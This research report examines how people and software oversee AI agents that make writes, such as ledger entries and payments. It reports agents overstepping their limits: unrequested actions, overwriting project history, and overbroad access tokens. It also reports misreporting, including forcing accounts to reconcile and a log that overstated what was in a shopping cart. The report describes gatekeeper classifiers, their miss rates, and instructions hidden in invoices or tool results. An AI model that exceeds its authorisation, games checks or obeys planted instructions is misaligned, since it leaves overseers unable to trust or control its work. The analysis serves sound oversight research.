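*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows a record of its steps. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate. In another task, a participant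 read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

### Do people do better if they set the rules in advance?

A company could try to avoid this stream of small decisions by having people set rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

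One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. A second group decided only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 53.9% of those seven. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 39.6%.

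The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which left the decision for later. When asked, people approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any requested one, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

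Unrequested actions can be welcome. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. No real money was at stake. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result. The difference between the third and first groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the third and second groups did not.

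Reviewers can also stop actions that should go ahead. In the group that approved everything, about 6% of the requested actions didn't happen, which would be omissions in an accounts-payable office.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The experiments differ in how common the errors were.

| Experiment | Share of items with a hidden error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One request per session | 13.6% |
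| PcMED Project, replies to patients | 22% | 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects in code | 33% | 39% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 50% | 54% |

Catch rates are generally higher where errors are more common. The tasks and people differ so much that this could be a coincidence, but psychologists have found the same pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, when they vary only how often targets appear in a search. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

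At an error rate of 0.1%, wrong writes are a tenth as common as the rarest targets in Wolfe's comparison. The effect may differ in size for invoices, because a reviewer checking an invoice knows where the amount should be, while someone searching a picture doesn't know where the target is. The effect does occur in trained professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners.

Reviewers may miss rare errors partly because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. If its conclusion is right, telling reviewers to slow down won't help much. In earlier studies, people who were forced to wait before answering still missed more targets when targets were rare.

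Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, is a separate problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

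Reviewers would trust an accounts-payable agent that gets 99.9% of its entries right far more than a system that had read ten mammograms correctly. Some of that trust would be justified, because a reviewer who disagreed with the agent at random would usually be wrong.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight wears down the skills it requires, because people stop paying close attention when they repeatedly approve requests and lose the expertise to judge work they no longer do. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and long-term loss of skill is harder to demonstrate than fatigue within one session.

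Even a careful, skilled reviewer can't catch a wrong write without seeing the relevant facts. If the approval screen leaves out the invoice, the reviewer can judge only whether the amount is plausible. A forged invoice is harder to catch because the entry will match it. To detect the forgery, the reviewer would have to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

### Three approvals at Citibank

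In August 2020, Citibank made a payment error that didn't involve AI. It meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics maker Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, even though three people had approved the transaction.

According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, the bank's software could make the interest payment only by treating the whole loan as repaid. Staff therefore had to fill in three fields to direct the principal, the sum originally lent, to an internal account. The employee who entered the transaction filled in one, and the second and third people to review it also believed that one was enough. The third approved it with a note that the principal was going to the internal account.

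The software showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. It looked normal to anyone who expected the $7.8 million interest payment to go out.

If three reviewers each catch half of all errors independently, one error in eight gets past all three. At Citibank, all three shared the same misunderstanding, so the second and third approvals added no protection. An office that has two clerks approve each change to bank details could have the same problem if both look at the same screen and follow the same instructions. It would be safer for one clerk to check the invoice and the other to call the supplier.

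Staff noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for Citibank in 2022.

### Fewer decisions and approval of plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people read plans more carefully, and a person who approves one plan instead of 50 commands has more time to think. But users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans users approved.

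Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough by itself. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 requests blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than those who saw 18.

A good plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one it took. In one case, the agent's list gave a start date of 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Citibank's staff also had a sound plan, but their settings didn't carry it out. Someone who approves a plan still needs a way to compare it with the resulting writes.

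Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing related changes as a batch. The accounts-payable agent could present its 400 daily payments as one list, with those that differ most from a supplier's usual amount at the top. This makes unusual payments easier to spot, but a small mistake on a routine invoice could go unnoticed near the bottom. Changes to bank details should probably get a separate review.

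### Showing the evidence beside the request

Better displays have had mixed results. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise an agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

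In the third study, the list was part of a full interface that linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong, and the ticks may have reassured participants.

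For a ledger, this favours showing the reviewer the original invoice rather than the agent's account of it. A stronger version is to have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the agent's decision, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to prevent anchoring. The clerk could type the bank account number from the invoice without seeing the agent's entry, and software could compare the two. This resembles the double data entry described earlier, which had about half the error rate of single entry in clinical research. Typing the number takes longer than clicking "approve", so the office would want to reserve this check for its most dangerous writes.

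### Planting test errors

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, one solution is to plant known errors among the writes they check. Many countries require airport scanners to insert fake weapons into the images of passengers' bags and then tell the screener it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. Adding 50 searches with known targets and immediate feedback improved detection in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

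The benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones. An office that plants only wrong amounts would therefore train its reviewers to find wrong amounts, and they might still miss altered bank details. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in an earlier study improved detection. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

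In a study of people working with agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterward, though practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

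Planted errors also let the office measure its catch rate, which it otherwise has to guess. Suppose that each day a reviewer checks 100 writes and staff add five wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 30 of the 60 errors planted over 12 days, the catch rate for errors of that kind is about 50%, with a margin of roughly 13 percentage points either way. The software must stop the planted writes from taking effect even if the reviewer approves them.

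### Timing the checks

Zhou and colleagues model when to check an agent's work in order to minimise time. They count the time spent confirming that the work so far is right, diagnosing where it went wrong, correcting the agent, and redoing the steps from the error onwards. Suppose an eight-step task goes wrong at step 2 and each step takes the agent 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 140 seconds redoing seven steps. If the user checks after step 4, it spends 60 seconds redoing three.

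In a simplified version where every step has the same error rate p, the expected time spent on a check after n steps, including any repair, is

t_c + Σ (1 − p)^(k−1) p [k t_d + t_f + (n − k + 1) t_r],

where the sum runs over every step k, from 1 to n, at which the first error could occur. Here t_c is the time to confirm the result, t_d the time to inspect one step, t_f the time to explain the correction, and t_r the time to redo one step. The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task and lets the error rate and times vary between steps. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that takes the least time.

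When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly the square root of 2t_c/[p(t_d + t_r)]. If confirming takes three minutes (t_c), inspecting a step takes 30 seconds (t_d) and redoing one takes 20 seconds (t_r), the best interval is about 27 steps at an error rate (p) of 1% and 270 at 0.01%. An agent with a hundredth of the error rate therefore needs a tenth as many checks, assuming that confirming more steps at once takes no more time.

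Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, but those with a late error took 4.5% more.

The model suits a month-end close better than separate supplier payments, because a mistake in one payment doesn't require the agent to redo the others. It also assumes that a user who checks will always recognise an error, which the experiments on silent errors contradict. It measures only time, so the only loss it includes from a wrong payment is the seconds needed to repeat it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate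 the agent is. For the accounts-payable office, that would mean a check before money leaves the bank, even if the next scheduled check were 200 writes away.

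## Can repeated runs and automatic checks remove errors before they are written?

Automatic checks can remove most random errors before a write takes effect, but they are much less effective against mistakes that an agent makes every time. An operator can run the agent several times and take a vote, test each proposed write against fixed rules, or have a second model approve it.

### A million steps without an error

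*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting. It was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every one right.

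Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, handled a single move. The prompt gave the previous move, the position of every disk and the strategy to follow, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both problems often occurred alongside confused reasoning.

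Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. Any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the right answer k ahead. The wrong sequence contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore

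(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)^(−s).

(Meyerson and colleagues use p for the success rate, so their fraction is the other way up.)

With an error rate of 1% and a million steps, accepting an answer once it leads by two votes gives almost no chance of getting every step right. A lead of three gives about a 36% chance and a lead of four about 99%, because each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer. A lead of four takes only about 4.1 answers per step on average. For a billion steps, a lead of six would give a 99.9% chance.

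The steps have to be small, though. If each answer covers many moves, two runs will rarely agree on all of them, and the number of runs needed for one answer to take the lead grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

If the accounts-payable agent's runs make their mistakes independently, requiring a lead of two votes would cut its wrong writes from 500 a year to one every two years, at an error rate of 0.1%. This would take slightly more than two runs per write on average. Each run would have to propose the payment without sending it, and other software would then send it once. Otherwise the supplier would be paid twice.

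### When every run makes the same mistake

Errors were nearly independent between runs on the Towers of Hanoi. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. Even so, one of the million moves needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers they published for that move, the model assumed disk 14 was at the top of a peg when it was at the bottom. Two of the competing answers contained the same illegal move and differed only in how the result was written, so the votes for that move were split.

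Each move also had one right answer, which followed from the strategy in the prompt. Many ledger entries are like that. But if the company has no rule on whether a laptop repair counts as IT or maintenance, a vote shows only which account the model picks most often.

The invoice due on 03/04 is a worse case, because every run with the same faulty instructions would read the date as 4 March and the vote would be unanimous. Suppose half of the agent's 500 wrong writes are random slips and the other half are on invoices it always misreads. Voting would remove nearly all the slips but leave the 250 errors on misread invoices.

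As more runs vote on an answer, accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the model's most common answer is right, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). Voting therefore increases errors on an invoice that the agent gets wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way. Voting works much better when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right one can win with less than half the votes. It also wouldn't help with the tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed on every try in Li and colleagues' tests, because no run gave the right answer.

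N runs whose errors have a correlation of r are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight runs with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 votes. The paper tried to reduce the correlation on competition mathematics by giving each run a different strategy, but this didn't work.

Using different models is more promising, but different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a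 vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the right answer didn't always win the vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a vote loses when models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the errors are debatable, and the models' mistakes may overlap less when they read invoices. Still, an office that treated a unanimous vote as nearly certain would be taking a large risk.

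### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Lyzr, make a much bolder claim for voting. Their Six Sigma Agent splits a business task into small actions and has several cheap models attempt each one. A separate program then groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000", and picks the largest group. The researchers report that five votes cut a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and that adding up to eight more votes when the first five are contested cuts it to 3.4 per million.

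According to the paper's appendix, those figures come from a formula for independent votes, so they are calculations, not measurements. For 13 votes with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4, which is the traditional Six Sigma target for manufacturing defects. The formula for 13 votes also doesn't describe a system that usually stops at five. If the votes are independent, at least four of the first five will be wrong about 30 times in a million, and such a clear majority would not trigger more votes.

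Correlation between the models' errors matters far more than either problem. Patel and colleagues put it at 0.08 for different model families, far below Kohli's average of 0.39. Even at 0.08, their own formula for correlated errors leaves an error rate of about 0.4%, however many models vote. That is about a twelfth of the 5% rate for a single model, but over 500,000 writes a year it still means about 2,000 errors, compared with fewer than two at the advertised rate.

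A split vote is still useful because it shows which cases are uncertain. In one example, the models split 3 to 2 on how serious a security problem was, which prompted a person to review it.

### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can check a proposed write against rules without using a model. Suppose again that the agent enters a $1,450 invoice for stationery as $1,540.

| Rule | Example it catches | Example it lets through |
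|---|---|---|
| Schema: each field has the right type and format | A due date of 31 February | $1,540 instead of $1,450 |
| Range: the value is plausible | $1.45 million for stationery | $1,540 instead of $1,450 |
| Balance: debits equal credits | An entry with one side missing | $1,450 charged to the travel account |
| Three-way match: the invoice agrees with the order and the record of goods received | $1,540 instead of $1,450 | The right amount sent to the wrong bank account |
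| State check: the record now holds the intended values | A payment marked as sent that never left | An intended value that was wrong to begin with |

Under the balance rule, bookkeepers enter every transaction at least twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so a missing line or unequal amount shows up at once. But the rule compares only the totals. If the agent charges stationery to the travel account, or enters the same wrong amount on both sides, the entry still balances. The rule would therefore catch many of the missing lines in *Crypto Accounting Bench* but none of the wrong accounts.

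A three-way match is stronger because it uses outside evidence. It works only if that evidence is independent, so an agent that can edit purchase orders shouldn't also match invoices to them. The match also stops some correct invoices, such as those with an unexpected delivery charge, so offices usually allow a small tolerance. A 2% tolerance would let through any error of up to $29 on the $1,450 invoice.

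Unlike a tired reviewer, a rule gives the same result every time. It therefore catches close to 100% of some types of error and none of others, so its overall catch rate depends on which errors the agent makes. An agent required to pass a rule may also do so without fixing the error, as models did in AccountingBench when they forced accounts to reconcile. When an invoice fails a rule, sending it to a person is safer than having the agent retry until the numbers agree.

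### Checking before trying again

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports a direct experimental test of one state check for the lost replies that lead an agent to pay twice. When a reply is missing or unclear, the tested software waits and then reads the record. It stops if the change is there. Otherwise, it tries once more with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat.

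They ran a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two simulated tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which the model repeated an action while recording an invoice.

| Faults | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 52% | 16% |
| High | 76% | 20% |

These rates are far higher than an office should expect, because 35% of actions timed out at the high level. The comparison also puts the baseline agent at a slight disadvantage, because it was instructed to retry without checking first. Results were similar on the other task, setting up a customer account, though with 25 runs per setting, two of the six reductions in duplicates narrowly missed statistical significance.

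In a separate trial, an agent that checked the record and never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried, with duplicates in about 20% and 28% of runs respectively. So most of the benefit comes from checking the record. Duplicates can still occur because some databases are slow to show changes, and an agent that checks too soon won't see the first payment and can make a second.

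The check also has to cover every important field. If it tests only whether the invoice exists in the ledger, a half-finished entry with no amount will pass. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its contents and the time, so a reworded retry would produce a new one. A key made from the supplier and invoice number would be safer for the accounts-payable office.

Stronger models may need this protection less. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made no duplicate or unauthorised changes in 288 simulated recovery episodes. But by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

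### A second model as gatekeeper

Some programming agents now send risky actions to a second model, which decides whether they may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier. Read-only actions and edits to files in the user's project run without this check. For most other actions, including shell commands, a fast yes-or-no filter, biased towards blocking, runs first. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

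The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. It removed the tool results because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic published the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

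| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms but causes more misses. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

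In Anthropic's later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, notes that the classifier still missed 11%. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following plausible setup instructions that install a malicious package, because the command looks ordinary. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that independent testing found higher miss rates when requests were ambiguous.

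Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, gives its classifier more information by letting it open files before it allows or blocks an action. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier, a small model, needs this because a command to run a script can be safe or dangerous depending on the script. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from their own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly to find inconsistent decisions, which usually meant that the policy was unclear. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak publish no false-positive or false-negative rate, so these figures don't show how often the classifier is wrong.

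Anthropic's rates for overreach don't carry over to the accounts-payable agent, because the classifier judges whether the user authorised an action, and the office did ask the agent to enter invoices. If the rates did apply, the classifier would stop 415 of the agent's 500 wrong writes a year and about 2,000 correct ones, or roughly ten writes a day in total. The fast filter alone would stop about 467 wrong writes but also more than 42,000 correct ones. Since the agent reads invoices through a tool, a gatekeeper of this design would have no access to the correct amount, $1,450. A gatekeeper that could open the invoice might catch the error, but a fraudster could then hide instructions to it in the invoice.

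Both companies return the reason for a block to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in, or stops if it is running without a user. If an agent were entering invoices overnight, the rest of the batch would stay undone until somebody noticed.

### Which check suits which error?

| Check | Cost per write | Delay | Errors it catches best |
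|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Several full runs of the agent | Small if the runs are simultaneous; Patel and colleagues report 47% for five | Random slips |
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing once somebody has written them | Usually a fraction of a second | Malformed, unbalanced or mismatched entries |
| Checking before a retry | One extra read when a reply is unclear | A short wait | Duplicates and unfinished writes |
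| Gatekeeper model | One short model call, or two if the first objects | One or two model calls | Actions that nobody authorised |

The office should probably apply fixed rules to every write, because they cost so little, and save voting for work where the agent's answers vary from run to run. It can identify that work by running the agent five times on a few hundred old invoices. If the wrong answers are the same every time, more votes won't help, and the money would be better spent fixing the instructions.

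A forged letter asking the office to change a supplier's bank account could pass every check in the table. The new account number has a valid format, every run reads the same letter, the database stores exactly what the agent intended, and updating suppliers' details is part of the agent's job.

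## Do transaction and range limits contain the damage?

If software enforces them, limits contain the damage from errors that are very large or repeat very quickly, but they do little about small errors. Unlike the checks described so far, a limit works even when the mistake goes undetected. The forged letter would still fool the office, but if the agent can pay no more than $5,000 to a new bank account in the account's first month, the fraudster gets at most $5,000 that month. By then, the real supplier will probably have complained about its unpaid invoices.

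Limits on an office agent have close counterparts in industry.

| What the limit restricts | Accounts-payable office | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one write | No payment above $5,000 | A permitted range for each setpoint |
| Cumulative value | No more than $50,000 a day | A cap on the total change to a setpoint |
| Speed | No more than 50 payments an hour | A maximum step and a waiting time between changes |
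| Batch size | No more than 20 supplier records per update | One setpoint at a time |
| Scope of access | No access to bank details | A list of setpoints the agent may change |

Plants also have interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met. An interlock can keep a heater off until its fan is running, for example. A manual override lets an operator take control from the software. The office could copy both by holding every payment until the goods arrive and giving a manager a button that stops the agent.

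The scope of an agent's access is easy to neglect because excessive access does no harm until something goes wrong. This happened at the software company PocketOS, where an agent used an access token that allowed far more than its task needed.

### How much can the agent lose before someone stops it?

If every write is wrong and as large as the cap allows, the loss before a stop is at most

value cap × writes per hour × hours to detection.

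An agent that makes 250 writes an hour, each capped at $5,000, could make up to $2.5 million in erroneous writes if detection takes two hours. This assumes that someone stops the agent as soon as they notice the problem.

Normally only about 50 of the agent's 250 hourly writes are payments, but a malfunctioning agent could make 250 payments an hour if nothing prevented it. Limiting it to 50 payments an hour would lower the worst case to $500,000. Capping total payments at $50,000 a day would lower it to $50,000, however fast the agent works. But if nobody noticed the problem for ten working days, the loss could still reach $500,000.

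A cumulative cap also has to leave room for normal work. The office pays its suppliers $50 million a year, or $200,000 per working day, so a $50,000 cap on all payments would stop the agent about a quarter of the way through each day. The office could instead set a cap of $250,000 on all payments and keep the $50,000 cap for riskier ones, such as payments to new suppliers.

The running total must include payments that the agent has sent but the bank hasn't confirmed. Suppose two copies of the agent each read a total of $46,000 for the day, and each sends $4,000. Either payment alone would bring the total to $50,000, but together they bring it to $54,000.

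### The price of a low cap

A person has to review every payment above the cap, so a lower cap means more reviews. Suppose 10% of the office's 400 daily payments exceed $1,000, 1% exceed $5,000 and 0.1% exceed $20,000. These shares are invented, but they fit the office's average payment of $500. The table assumes three minutes per review, 50 payments an hour and two hours to detection.

| Cap per payment | Reviews per day | Review time per day | Largest possible loss |
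|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | 2 hours | $100,000 |
| $5,000 | 4 | 12 minutes | $500,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.4 | about 1 minute | $2 million |

Lowering the cap from $5,000 to $1,000 cuts the worst-case loss by 80% but requires ten times as many reviews, and busier reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors. A separate cap for each supplier would probably work better. If the cap is twice the supplier's largest past invoice, a $145,000 stationery bill goes to a person for review, while the monthly rent goes through without review.

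Limits make errors less severe but don't make them less frequent. If 100 of the office's 100,000 annual payments are wrong, and large payments are no more likely to be wrong than small ones, the $5,000 cap sends only about one of the 100 to a person. The ledger errors that cost $40 each to fix don't trigger any limit. Someone who knows the cap can also stay below it by sending forged invoices for $4,900.

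### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

The best-documented failures of limits did not involve AI agents. Conventional software caused Knight Capital's losses in 2012, and people entered the wrong values at Citigroup in 2022 and at the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb in 2026.

In July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, missed one of eight servers when installing new order-routing software. On 1 August, customers' orders activated an old function on that server. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes in response to 212 small customer orders, and that the company lost over $460 million.

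Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but it had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear instructions for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

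The SEC's market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), already required better controls. Under the rule, a broker must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

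The SEC's market access rule sets no dollar amounts. SEC staff leave the thresholds to each broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. That flexibility makes sense because a limit that suits a large bank would be too high for a small one, but it also lets brokers set limits too high to be effective. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists unreasonable thresholds among the problems found at firms, along with the exclusion of some types of order from checks.

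The rule requires financial controls to stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control," which is also a good requirement for agents. An agent can exceed its spending cap by mistake if it can edit the cap or if the cap exists only as a sentence in its instructions.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes what happened to the order.

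| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected at the start | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

A trader can override a soft block but not a hard one. The software listed 711 warnings of both kinds in a window that showed 18 at a time and had a button to override every soft block at once. The trader pressed the button without scrolling down. A final window then showed the remaining order's value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

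The most important missing control was a hard block on the order's total value. The limit for each stock was $2 billion, but the order averaged only about $1.3 billion per stock, so the limit would have stopped none of it if the order had been spread evenly. Similarly, a cap on each write does little against a large batch of wrong writes unless the batch has its own cap.

Citigroup's New York desk blocked orders with a total value above $4 billion, and the London desk later adopted the same limit. That limit would have stopped the entire $444 billion order. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order 50 times too large would still pass.

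The London desk had a soft block on total value at $100 million. That day the software lacked the market data to calculate the total, so it warned only that it couldn't find the value. Software should hold back a write when it can't work out whether the write is within its limit.

The slow pace of the sale limited the damage more than any warning did. The trading algorithm spread the sale over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The monitoring staff didn't raise the alarm in time, and one team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

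Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. The bank then restored the 5% threshold and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

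### Bithumb's missing ceiling

On 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to give customers 620,000 won, about $420, in a promotion. It credited 249 of them with 620,000 bitcoins instead, worth about $41 billion, as Jin (2026) reports in *Bithumb's Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges*. Some customers rushed to sell, and bitcoin's price on the exchange fell by 17%.

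Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins. Its software was supposed to compare payouts with its holdings, but the check failed, largely because balances took about 24 hours to update, according to Insurance Journal's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* (2026). The company's chief executive told parliament that a system upgrade had left out a step requiring several approvals. Asked by a lawmaker, he said Bithumb could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoins by mistake, according to Financial News's *'60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal' Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

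Bithumb took back 99.7% of the coins before anyone traded them and recovered most of the rest, leaving about 125 missing. It also paid customers about $1.6 million in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*). The final cost was tiny compared with $41 billion, but only because nearly all the coins were still in accounts that Bithumb controlled. A bank can't count on having that control once a payment reaches another bank.

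The errors at Citigroup and Bithumb were both correct numbers entered in the wrong unit. A rule that allows any number up to a million would accept 620,000 in any unit, so software has to convert the amount in each write into a common currency before comparing it with a limit.

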